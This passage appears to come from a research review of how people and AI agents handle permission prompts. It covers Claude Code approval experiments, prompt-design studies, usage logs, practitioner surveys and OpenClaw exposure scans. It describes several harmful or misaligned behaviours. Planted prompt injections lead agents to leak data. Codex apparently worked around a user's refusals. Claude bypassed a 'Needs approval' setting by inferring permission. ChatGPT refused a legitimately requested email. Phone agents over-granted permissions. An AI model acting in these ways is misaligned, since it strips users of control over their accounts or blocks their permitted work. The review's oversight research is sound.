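Anthropic used a similar design to test approval prompts in Claude Code, and published the results in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in an environment built for the study. They knew that it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one routine approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its usual text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approval caused no damage.

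The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that the reviewer allowed.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
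| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

When the tester and the reviewer disagreed, the reviewer was right in 800 of 806 cases, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance.

The table also suggests that a person would add little as a second check. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked (137 of 937) but only 5% of those it let through (6 of 116). Blocking every command that either the testers or the reviewer caught would have stopped 943 (89.6%), only six more than the reviewer alone. The commands that the reviewer missed may also have been harder for people to recognize. The test doesn't show how well people would do if they saw only the cases the reviewer was unsure about, with an explanation.

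Testers also blocked the dangerous command less often as sessions went on, from about 17% of the time early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't report how many testers there were at each stage or whether the timing of the command was randomized. If it wasn't, testers who saw the command late may have differed from the rest, for example by approving things faster all along.

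Fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure. Even early on, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Fewer prompts might have kept their refusal rate from falling from 17% to 5%, but they would still have approved most of the commands. The students in Vance and colleagues' experiment started with a refusal rate of 87%, perhaps because they had a short list of things to refuse. Anthropic's testers had to recognize danger from the text of a command, and many may already have been used to such prompts.

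### How far the result reaches

The artificial setting probably made the testers look worse. They weren't working on their own projects, so a tester who knew that a destructive command threatened nothing of theirs could reasonably approve it. Browser research shows that this effect can be large. In two laboratory studies that Akhawe and Felt review, people clicked through Firefox's identity warning 55% to 80% of the time, compared with 33% for a slightly later version in real browsing. In one of those studies, 46% of participants said afterward that they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

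People heeded the Firefox warning 20% to 45% of the time in the laboratory and 67% of the time in real browsing, or about 1.5 to 3.4 times as often. If real stakes improved Anthropic's testers by the same factor, they would have blocked roughly 20% to 46% of the commands, well above 13.6% but far below 89%. This estimate could be too high, since the Firefox wording had changed between the studies and Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

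The choice of commands also matters because each one was clearly dangerous and, since it replaced a routine prompt, probably had little to do with the tester's task. Anthropic built its reviewer to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, so it is well suited to obvious cases. Overreach is often less obvious because it arises from the task. In a test with vague requests, Claude Code's reviewer approved more than half of the out-of-scope actions. A user may also have information that the reviewer lacks, such as which files belong to a colleague.

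People can make better approval decisions when they understand the action. When Yan asked participants to approve each of an assistant's everyday actions, they approved 40.3% of those that overreached, while Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands. Most people can judge whether an assistant should announce their travel plans in public, but a shell command can be hard to judge even for a programmer. The gap doesn't measure the effect of plain language, because the studies differ in too many other ways, such as the number of prompts.

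The experiment also doesn't show how often the reviewer stops harmless work. A reviewer that blocked every action would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands, but the agent couldn't have done any work. Anthropic separately reports that the reviewer blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions in its own employees' work. Suppose that rate and the 89% both held for a user whose agent took 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. The reviewer would stop about nine of the ten, along with about 40 harmless actions, so about four out of five blocks would be mistakes. Each mistake may do little harm, because Claude usually finds another way to do the task. But mistaken blocks matter when comparing a reviewer with a person, and Anthropic doesn't report how often its testers refused harmless requests either.

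Anthropic also had a product decision to justify, since it published the study in its announcement of the new default. A research vendor recorded the testers' answers, and bias in the counting could hardly produce a gap of 75 points. The company's interest matters more for its choice of comparison. Anthropic compared its reviewer with what it calls an average user clicking through prompts, which is the right comparison for choosing a default for most customers. In an earlier post, it acknowledged that for someone who approves every action carefully, switching to the reviewer is "arguably a regression".

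The study also tested only Claude Code's existing approval prompts. It gives strong evidence that people approve obviously dangerous commands in such prompts, but it can't show how they would respond to better ones.

### Prompts that state the consequence

Many coding agents ask users to approve a command without explaining what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a paper on how agents handle files, gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". Approving this routine-looking command lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. Of the 290 reports the paper analyzes, 31 involved prompts that gave users too little information to make an informed decision.

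Few experiments appear to have tested how people respond to prompts designed for agents, and those experiments are small. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether better information changes what people approve. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send the auditor that file. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

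The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the prompt, 20 to each. The basic version briefly described the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant steps and stated the result, for example that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows". It didn't label the action a violation, so participants still had to check it against the user's instruction. Each person judged six harmful requests and six harmless ones.

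| Version of the prompt | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instruction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Participants who saw the fullest prompt approved fewer than half as many harmful requests as those who saw the short description. They also refused slightly more harmless requests, but the increase was far too small to suggest that they were refusing everything.

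Most of the improvement came from adding information, and the benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, stating the consequence lowered harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Participants decided about five seconds faster with the consequence than with the log. They also understood the requests slightly better, although the difference in understanding could also be due to chance. For violations that depended on several linked steps, participants approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either version. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

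Half the requests in this experiment were harmful, which would be an extraordinary rate in real use. If 1 in 100 were harmful and people behaved exactly as they did in the study, those shown the fullest prompt would allow 24 harmful actions per 10,000 requests instead of 55. They would also refuse about 580 more harmless requests and, if each decision took the median time, spend an extra 47 hours deciding. Using this prompt might be worthwhile before an agent sends a client's records, but not before every file edit. The study's sessions lasted about 20 minutes, so they don't show whether people would still read the prompt after a month.

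A prompt like this also needs software that correctly works out the consequence. In the experiment on people, the statements were accurate. When Hossain and colleagues tested their monitoring software separately on 120 harmful requests, it missed seven and couldn't reach a conclusion on six. When the same software blocked actions without asking anyone, it cut one agent's harmful actions from 52 to 6 in 120 runs, while the agent completed 100 harmless tasks instead of 104. Hossain and colleagues therefore suggest that the software block clear violations and pass only uncertain cases to a person. People would then see fewer prompts, and each would be a more reliable sign of trouble, which is part of what made browsers' malware warnings effective.

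A clear summary can be a problem if people stop checking it. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and others in which a new display helped people find errors in an agent's work faster but also made them more confident when they were wrong. They recommend linking each statement to the evidence behind it and testing whether people notice when a summary is false. People may not use the links, though, since hardly anyone in the browser data opened the extra details.

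Another proposal, from *Let the Agent Do It?*, is for prompts to show whether users can undo an action, and to give a stronger warning or ask for a second confirmation if they can't. The paper's interviews suggest that users already think this way. One developer, for example, relied on backups to make an agent's mistakes recoverable. The study didn't test such a prompt, and the browser research suggests that the second confirmation may add little. Showing whether an action can be undone could still help Marta treat deleting a draft differently from emailing a tenant, because she can restore the draft but can't take back the email.

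Designers also choose when to ask users for approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes an experiment by Zhou and others in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at intermediate steps rather than only at the end. An early check can let people catch a mistake before the agent builds on it, but the participants' preference doesn't show that they would catch more mistakes this way.

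Some researchers test approval requests on language models instead of people. In part of *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a model receives the user's request and a proposed action, then approves or rejects the action. Such tests can show whether an approval request contains enough information for a sound decision, but not whether a busy user would read it.

All of these experiments concern prompts shown at the moment of action. The Android study is still the closest comparison for the screens people see when they connect an account, and it suggests that a list of resources won't tell most users what they are risking. Better connection screens and better approval prompts would help users with different decisions. When Marta connects her account, she can decide whether her agent should ever send email, but she can't yet judge a particular message. A prompt before sending can show her the recipient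 and the attachment.

### When the agent answers the prompt

Some agents operate a phone by reading its screen and tapping buttons, so they can also answer its permission requests. The user may never see a warning that the phone's designers wrote for a person. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested whether instructions could make such agents more selective about granting permissions.

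One added sentence told the agent to consider whether the task required the permission. This substantially reduced unnecessary grants by the models that had been granting permissions freely. Gemini and Qwen still granted most of the permissions their tasks needed, but GPT and Doubao refused more of the needed permissions too. A longer, four-step instruction told the agent to deny anything not strictly necessary. This nearly eliminated unnecessary grants for every model, but the agents also refused many more of the permissions they needed.

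## Usage logs, interviews and product reviews

Participants in experiments make decisions about a made-up mailbox or a stranger's code, and they may be more or less careful with their own files and deadlines. Anthropic has published several figures on what people do with Claude Code in their own work. In interviews and surveys, users have given some of their reasons, and researchers who tried the products have checked whether the settings work as labeled.

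### What Claude Code users approve

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its approval prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement. Anthropic had earlier put the figure at 93%. When Claude presents a plan for a task and asks for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many people click through prompts by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't show that users are inattentive, because most prompts concern routine commands that a careful user would approve too. If one prompt in a hundred asked for something the user ought to refuse, a person who judged every prompt perfectly would still approve 99%. Plans are also a different kind of request, since a user may reject a safe plan because they want the work done another way. Telling careful approval from careless approval requires knowing what was in the prompt, so the experiment that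 deliberately showed dangerous commands to 1,053 testers is better evidence of inattention. The 39% does show that Claude Code's users readily push back on requests they have an opinion about.

Neither figure includes actions that Claude took without asking. By the summer of 2026, many users had removed permission prompts by writing standing rules or choosing full access mode.

| What users had done | Share |
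|---|---|
| Written a rule allowing shell commands | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Allowed every shell command | 5% |
| Allowed a program that can run any code | another 43% |
| Used full access mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users |
| Started in full access mode | 25% of interactive sessions |

A shell command is a typed instruction to the computer's operating system. If the 5% and the 43% are shares of all active command-line users, as Anthropic's wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. The share of users with a rule was growing by roughly one percentage point a week.

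The last two rows measure different things. The 62% includes anyone who tried full access mode even once in the spring, so it overstates how many people rely on it. The 25% is a share of sessions, so people who open Claude Code many times a day weigh more heavily in it. Neither figure measures how many users normally work without prompts.

These choices also affect the 97% approval rate, which counts only the prompts people answer. Users in full access mode get no prompts, so the rate leaves them out. Users with broad rules get fewer routine prompts and are asked only about actions their rules don't cover.

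### Why allowing Python allows almost anything

Anthropic gives "Bash(python:*)" as an example of a broad rule. It lets Claude run any command that begins with "python". Python is an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it is given, either in a file or in the command itself. That code can delete a folder, open a file of passwords, send the contents to a website, or start other programs, including ones the user never allowed. A user who allows "python" but forbids "rm", the usual command for deleting files, hasn't prevented deletion, because a couple of lines of Python can also delete files.

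A rule that lets an agent run certain commands without approval usually seems reasonable when someone writes it. Suppose a developer is tired of approving "python run_tests.py" forty times a day and allows all Python commands. Weeks later, the agent reads a web page with a planted instruction to collect the passwords stored on the computer. If the agent follows the instruction, it can do everything in Python without triggering an approval prompt. Even without an attacker, the rule the developer wrote for running tests would let the agent run a script that clears an old data folder it decides is in the way.

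Rules for Node, which runs JavaScript, and for Ruby have the same effect. So do rules that let a package manager, a program that installs and runs software components, run a project's own scripts. The project's files define those scripts, and a coding agent's job is to edit those files. A rule that allows a code formatter is much narrower because a formatter normally does only one task.

Automatic mode suspends certain broad rules. Anthropic describes its list of these rules as best effort and expects any such list to be incomplete. A sandbox gives firmer protection because its limits apply no matter which program runs. But users have to configure it for each new capability, and a task that needs the internet weakens the isolation.

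Marta will never write a rule for Python, but she might well click "always allow actions on this site" for her webmail. Those actions include forwarding and deleting mail and changing the address for password resets. In both cases the user has one use in mind, but the rule covers everything the program or site can do.

### How habits change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares newer and more experienced users of Claude Code. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

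Experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work Claude does between a user's message and the point where it stops. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from checking each action beforehand to letting Claude work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That account is plausible, but users' reasons for interrupting Claude only partly support it. When Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in the largest group (32%). In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of these interruptions must have stopped unwanted actions, but the categories don't show how many. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway.

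Interrupting an agent also works only if someone is watching and the harm is slow enough to stop. It suits coding fairly well because a developer can test the result before releasing it. It would do little to help Marta if her agent emailed a tenant's bank details to the wrong person, because the message would be sent before she could stop it.

The comparison by experience mixes the effect of habit with preferences users already had. The study covers accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and appeared on February 18, 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use a coding agent that heavily may have wanted more automation from the start. At the time, Claude Code prompted users about each action by default, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of the rise may come from people finding the setting they already preferred. Following the same users over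 time, and comparing heavy with light users at the same stage, would help separate habit from preference.

Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest ones grew quickly between October 2025 and January 2026. The length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling somewhat. People who have turned off approval may find it hard to keep watching the screen for 45 minutes.

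Claude also limits itself by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. These questions may be more useful than standard approval prompts, because Claude asks when it is unsure, while standard prompts appear whenever an action falls into a broad class. The study doesn't establish whether Claude asked at the right moments.

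Anthropic also analyzed 998,481 tool calls by agents that other developers had built on its models. Claude classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% as involving a person in some way. It classified only 0.8% of actions as irreversible, but that is about 8,000 calls in this sample, and a single customer email can do lasting damage. People were involved less often in complex tasks (67%) than in those of minimal complexity (87%), even though mistakes in complex tasks are harder to spot.

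The human-involvement figures are probably too high. In manual checks, Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, but it was nearly always right when it detected no involvement. Anthropic could also see only single calls, not the sessions they belonged to, so its data, like permission lists, doesn't show when harmless steps combine into something risky.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

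None of these figures measure whether working without prompts leads to more harm. To study that, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026, using only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on severity and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10.

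Anthropic found serious harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode. It defined serious harm as an action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested, so it doesn't depend on the cutoff of 7.

The comparison between the two modes may still depend on who chose which mode. Users who followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes work themselves would have done that work under manual approval. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if the two modes were equally safe, because more could go wrong in them.

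Counting only flagged sessions can also make the two modes look different when they aren't. In an invented example, each mode has 1,000 sessions, ten of which involve serious harm. The safety systems flag all twenty harmful sessions, but also 150 harmless ones under manual approval and 390 in automatic mode. Serious harm then appears in 10 of 160 flagged manual sessions (6.3%) and 10 of 400 flagged automatic ones (2.5%), although the real rate is 1% in both. Readers would need the total number of sessions in each mode and the share flagged to rule this out, and Anthropic's announcement gives neither. It also omits the number of graded sessions, so nobody outside the company can calculate a margin of error.

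The "manual approval" group also includes actions that users did not approve one by one. Nearly half of command-line users had allowed some shell commands in advance, and those commands ran without a prompt, so some of the harm in that group may have come from actions the user never saw. This hardly matters to a company choosing a default, because the figures compare the settings as people really use them, but it makes the figures much less useful for judging whether reading prompts prevents harm.

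Some biases could instead make automatic mode look worse than it is. Automatic mode lets Claude work for longer, and a longer session has more chances to go wrong. If automatic sessions contained more actions, their lower rate of harm would understate the mode's advantage. A count of serious harm per thousand actions, across all sessions and for similar kinds of work, would be better evidence than the flagged sessions.

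### What software practitioners grant and refuse

Logs don't record why people approve. Researchers led by Larissa Salerno interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. All of them used AI agents, mostly coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot.

Nearly half the people interviewed said they understood their agent's behavior only partly or not at all. They could judge the output, the changed files and the log, but they were unsure how the tool decided what to do, when it would ask permission and where their data went. One had little idea what the "sub-agents" (extra agents that a main agent starts to share the work) were doing. Another trusted the tool but added that this "doesn't mean it does what it claims to".

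Survey respondents were more confident, and 73.0% said they fully understood their agent. Yet 62.6% of the same group sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed, so at least 41 of the 115 respondents gave both answers. The answers conflict less if people take "understanding" to mean understanding the result. A developer can follow every line of a finished change without knowing which other files the agent opened, just as Marta can check a total without knowing whose emails her agent read.

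The practitioners had fairly clear views about what to allow.

| Kind of request or condition | Answer | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| Agent works in an isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
| Access has clear limits | More likely to grant | 81.3% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| Request doesn't fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
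| Sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
| Email or other personal information | Would never grant | 58.9% |
| Full administrator rights | Would never grant | 56.1% |

Trust affected these decisions as well. Just over half were more willing to grant a request if they trusted the tool or its vendor, or if safeguards limited risky actions. Whether an action could be undone also mattered, and one developer preferred to delete files personally.

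Nearly all the practitioners were comfortable with read-only access, which prevents an agent from deleting a folder but does little to prevent leaks. If the agent can also make web requests, it may be able to send the folder's contents elsewhere. The practitioners partly addressed this risk by refusing to give agents access to sensitive data, but this only works if they know which folders contain it.

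When prompts appeared, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. Respondents could choose several answers to some questions, so these groups may overlap. Most said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain more privileges (76.6%) and at requests they hadn't expected (63.6%). A third said they had become less careful over time. One developer with a three-hour deadline described reading nothing, then testing the result and shipping it.

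Respondents probably overstate their caution in such answers. They may remember the few requests they read closely and forget the many they clicked through. Someone who says on a survey that they would never grant access to sensitive files may also start Claude Code in full access mode on a laptop full of them, and would then never be asked for permission. The study doesn't link anyone's answers to their logs, so it can't show how often this happens.

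Two interviewees described problems with agent permissions. One developer gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another refused several of Codex's requests while fixing a fault, after which Codex stopped asking and carried on. The developer thought it had worked around the refusals but couldn't tell whether its new approach respected them. Vendors generally want an agent to try another approach when someone blocks an action, so the researchers propose letting users specify how much a refusal rules out. For example, a user could forbid an agent only from reading a password file, or from attempting anything that needs the password.

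People wanted better records more than they wanted more prompts, with 57.9% asking for a lasting log of what the agent had done and 56.1% for finer control over what it could reach. With a log, the developer whose agent changed the wrong projects could have found out which ones without searching, though it wouldn't have prevented the changes. But more information also means more to review, and 42.1% said they already sometimes skipped or cut short their review of the agent's reasoning because of lack of time, fatigue or the volume of material.

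The sample limits how well these percentages generalize. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, social media and Reddit, and more than half of the survey respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil. People who volunteer for a study on agent permissions may also care more about permissions than most people do. The reasons people gave in the interviews are more useful than the exact percentages from the survey.

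### Ordinary consumers

There is less evidence about people who don't work in software, and most of it doesn't come from observing them use a real agent. The closest comparison is a study by Wu and colleagues, in which participants often let an imaginary assistant share data that a task didn't need. They also withheld data that it did need. Across the requests, they withheld a child's name 65.1% of the time and passport information 54.0% of the time.

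People seem to have decided what to share based more on how private the information sounded than on whether the task required it. They shared the name of an online workspace in 88.9% of the cases where the task didn't need it, perhaps because it sounded harmless and technical. Deciding this way protects passports fairly well, but it is less effective for dull-sounding information that helps an attacker, such as the name of the system where a company keeps its files.

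Wu's participants differed most from the practitioners on email. When a work task called for data from email, they agreed to share it in 81% of cases and chose "never" in 10%. Among the practitioners, 58.9% said they would never give an agent email or other personal information. The questions were different, and a coding agent rarely has any reason to read email, so a developer loses little by refusing. Marta, by contrast, has to give the agent access to her mailbox or add up the invoices herself.

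Wu's figures may understate how freely people share. The researchers first asked participants about their privacy concerns to make them more cautious, and warned them throughout that the assistant could collect unnecessary data. A company that wants people to use its product does neither. The figures may also overstate sharing, because the data belonged to a scenario and nobody could steal it. Participants who knew AI well and used it often were more willing to share, which fits the rise of automatic approval among experienced Claude Code users. Neither study shows that experience makes people share more or approve actions automatically.

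*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines real use through Reddit posts about OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers and instruct through chat apps. A language model selected first-person accounts from 1.1 million posts and comments written between January and April 2026, then recorded what each writer cared about, which part of the agent was involved and whether the writer got what they wanted. This left 73,093 posts for analysis.

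The values expressed in these posts were more often about the conditions around the agent's work than about its answers. They were linked especially often to its running costs, access, records, rules for asking permission and installation, relative to how often each came up overall. Users settle most of these before a task begins, which is awkward because they don't yet know what the agent will find or try.

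Writers got what they valued in 67.7% of posts about how well the agent did its task, but in only 10.7% of posts about exposure to risk. People write about risk when something has gone wrong or worries them, and rarely when nothing has, so the lower figure doesn't measure how often users are harmed. It does suggest that users can be content with an agent's results while being unhappy about its access, a complaint that a vendor would miss if it measured only completed tasks.

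OpenClaw's Reddit users aren't typical consumers either. They chose to install an open-source agent, and they write about it in public. The language model that selected the posts also made mistakes. In a check of 50 posts, 90% of those it selected were real first-person accounts, and it found 78% of the accounts it should have selected.

*PrivWeb* (2025) describes a smaller study of agents that read and operate web pages. In the first stage, the researchers found that the 15 participants only partly understood what such agents do with the information on a page. They then built a tool that tells users about private information on the page and lets them control its use. In a laboratory test with 14 people, the tool protected privacy better than notification alone or no help, and participants didn't find it mentally tiring. Both groups were very small, and a laboratory session gives little evidence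 of how people would respond after seeing many notifications.

### Settings that don't match their labels

A careful user can still end up with the wrong permissions if a setting's description is wrong. Controls are common in agent products. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 products as of April 2026 and found that 16 let users limit the agent's scope, 15 asked for approval during the work and 14 let users write policies.

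Michael and Roesner tested how such controls behave in five products: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its ordinary chat mode and its agent mode. They set up new accounts in May and June 2026 and connected the chatbots to a Gmail account made for the test. They then granted a few permissions, requested the same tasks under each setting, withdrew the permissions and tried the tasks again.

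Claude offered three settings for each Gmail permission: "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". With draft creation set to "Needs approval", Claude created a draft without asking. The browser's technical log showed that Claude had marked the action as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behavior at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on July 2.

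The harm in this case was slight because the researchers had asked for the draft, and a draft isn't sent to anyone. They didn't report that Claude sent mail in the same way. The problem is that the label "Needs approval" leads users to expect a chance to review each action before the agent takes it, and here an automated judgment removed that chance without notice. No other setting would have restored it, so users could only be sure of preventing unreviewed actions by blocking the tool.

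ChatGPT's agent mode offered no permission settings for the remote browser it controls. The agent opened Gmail through that browser, an action that needed permission in the ordinary chat. The permission rules applied only to the connector, so they had no effect when the agent reached the same mailbox through the browser. A user who had set every connector to ask first could reasonably believe that ChatGPT would always ask before reading their mail.

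Ordinary ChatGPT had the opposite problem. It asked before every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to turn the prompts off or approve something in advance. It also refused to send an email they had requested, because the text resembled a prompt injection. Codex had a clearly marked automated reviewer that was off by default. Turning it on applied it to every tool in the session, so a user couldn't have it review file edits while personally approving network access.

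Academic designs fail in a different way. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems. Twelve required little work from the user, eleven had rules with a precise formal meaning, and twelve enforced rules without relying on an AI model's judgment, but none did all three. For example, a system that lets users write rules in plain English is easy to use, but it usually needs another language model to translate the English into precise rules.

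The tests of commercial products have limits too, because they covered two companies, the researchers couldn't see inside the software, and an agent may behave differently on the next attempt. Repeating the draft test guards against the last problem for that finding. Finding a single broken setting doesn't require a large sample, though, and no usage log would have revealed this one, because a draft that Claude approved for itself looks the same in a log as a draft that someone wanted.

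### Withdrawing access

Users change their minds, finish tasks and stop using products, so they need a way to take permissions back. Only six of the 21 academic systems clearly provided one, and two of those allowed changes only between sessions. Commercial products did better, except for Claude Cowork, where reopening an old session restored its access to folders. Cowork's warning implied that starting a new task would end the permission. The researchers found that users could end it permanently only through the operating system's controls, where available, or by uninstalling the app.

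Michael and Roesner also cite a 2026 survey of 18 web agents by Yi Evie Zhang and Ge Wang, which found similar problems. Permissions were too coarse, and the options for withdrawing them were sometimes missing or deceptive. An agent could also have broader access than the user had approved during a task. For example, Marta might approve one search for a plumber's invoices and think she had permitted only that search. The agent's Google permission would still cover her whole mailbox, and turning down the next search wouldn't narrow it.

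Chats, saved files and memories remain after a user disconnects an app from ChatGPT, and old standing rules can persist in other products too. Claude Code keeps broad rules in the settings file during automatic mode, so a rule such as "allow python" applies again when a developer returns to manual approval months later. Users cannot recall an email the agent has sent or a file that someone else has downloaded.

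Because menus can be wrong, Marta's most reliable check is to test the agent directly, as the researchers did. After disconnecting Gmail, she could ask for the latest invoice in a new chat and then in an old one. If either chat turns up new mail, the agent still has access. If the old chat repeats last quarter's total, the agent may only be reading that chat's history, which she would have to delete separately.

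Since the tests, Anthropic has announced automated review as the default in most Claude apps. Many users now start in a mode that openly uses the kind of judgment Michael and Roesner found behind a "Needs approval" label. In its notice, Anthropic doesn't say whether users who still choose "Needs approval" will always get a prompt, or whether Cowork users can now withdraw access to a folder.

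## Internet scans of exposed agents and shared conversations

Researchers can look beyond a single test account by sending connection requests to addresses across the internet or searching public archives, and recording what a stranger can open. In 2026 they did this with OpenClaw, which people install themselves, and with items that users of Meta's Muse had shared by link.

The OpenClaw scans searched for the control page, where the owner talks to the agent in a browser and connects it to email, chat apps and other services. An intruder who gets into this page can also give the agent orders and use every connected account. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger started the program as a hobby project. It was called Clawdbot until January 27, 2026, then Moltbot for three days before it became OpenClaw.

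### Counting OpenClaw installations

Counts of OpenClaw installations published in early 2026 range from about 17,500 to 135,000. Some of the difference is real growth. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* describes a rise from around 1,000 installations to 21,639 in under a week, ending on January 31. But *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), published three days later by the security company Hunt.io, found only about 17,500, although the program was still spreading. Both companies searched their own scanning data for the title of the program's control page. Hunt.io's search was broader, covering all three of the program's names while Censys left out the newest, so its lower count probably reflects how much of the internet each company had recently scanned.

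Results also depend on which ports a scan covers. A port is a numbered channel on which a computer accepts connections, and OpenClaw normally uses 18789. Hunt.io found only 47.3% of installations there, with 30.1% on port 80 and 18.9% on port 443, the standard ports for websites. In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, a report for the security-rating company Bitsight, Cruz scanned only port 18789 and so may have missed about half of installations. Cruz still reached a higher total, more than 30,000, by scanning every day from January 27 to February 8 and counting each distinct installation. That total includes agents that their owners had already shut down, so fewer than 30,000 were online on that port at any one time.

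The largest of these counts came from SecurityScorecard, another security-rating company. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) dates the company's report to February 9, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* puts the count at 40,214 installations on 28,663 internet addresses. Neither figure is a count of owners, because one machine can respond on several ports and several machines can share an address. SecurityScorecard kept updating its total, which soon passed 135,000.

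Over the same period, the number of installations that SecurityScorecard linked to earlier breaches rose almost a hundredfold, from 549 to more than 53,000, while the total little more than tripled. New attacks are unlikely to explain such a sudden jump. A change in how the company matched addresses with breach records would explain it better. A match also doesn't show that anyone broke into OpenClaw, since the earlier breach may have involved other software at the same address.

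CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reports that Censys found 63,070 live OpenClaw installations on March 31. CyberDesserts describes this as a sharp fall from February's peak and attributes it partly to security warnings. If that peak is SecurityScorecard's count of 135,000, the comparison mixes two companies' methods. Censys's own count nearly tripled between January and March, though its method also changed.

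| Date in 2026 | Source of the count | What it counted | Installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 31 | Censys | Control pages with either of the two older names | 21,639 |
| February 3 | *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | Control pages with any of the three names | about 17,500 |
| January 27 to February 8 | Cruz | Every installation seen on the usual port on any day | over 30,000 |
| February 9 | SecurityScorecard | Installations, on 28,663 addresses | 40,214 |
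| Soon afterward | SecurityScorecard | Its updated total | over 135,000 |
| March 31 | Censys, in CyberDesserts | Installations that answered a probe that day | 63,070 |

A public "watchboard" lists an even higher number, 250,586 installations, according to AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online*. The watchboard records whether each installation is active, so its total may include agents that no longer run.

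### Reachable, unauthenticated and exploitable

Finding an agent's control page in a scan proves only that a stranger can reach the page. Most of the pages Censys found required a token, a secret string that works like a password. A strong token keeps strangers out, so the headline counts overstate how many agents a stranger could control. BeyondMachines' *Clawdbot Security Issues* reports more than 1,000 servers that required no login. Dividing that number by another company's total wouldn't give a reliable rate, because the scans used different methods and the number of installations was changing daily.

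Some agents were detectable from the internet even though outsiders could not open their control pages. Modat's *Moltbot Unmasked* (2026) searched for installations through multicast DNS, which devices use to tell others on a local network what services they offer. In late January, 1,487 machines were announcing the agent, often along with the computer's name and the location of its files. Modat could open a control page on 88 of them, about 6%. A separate search for control pages found 635.

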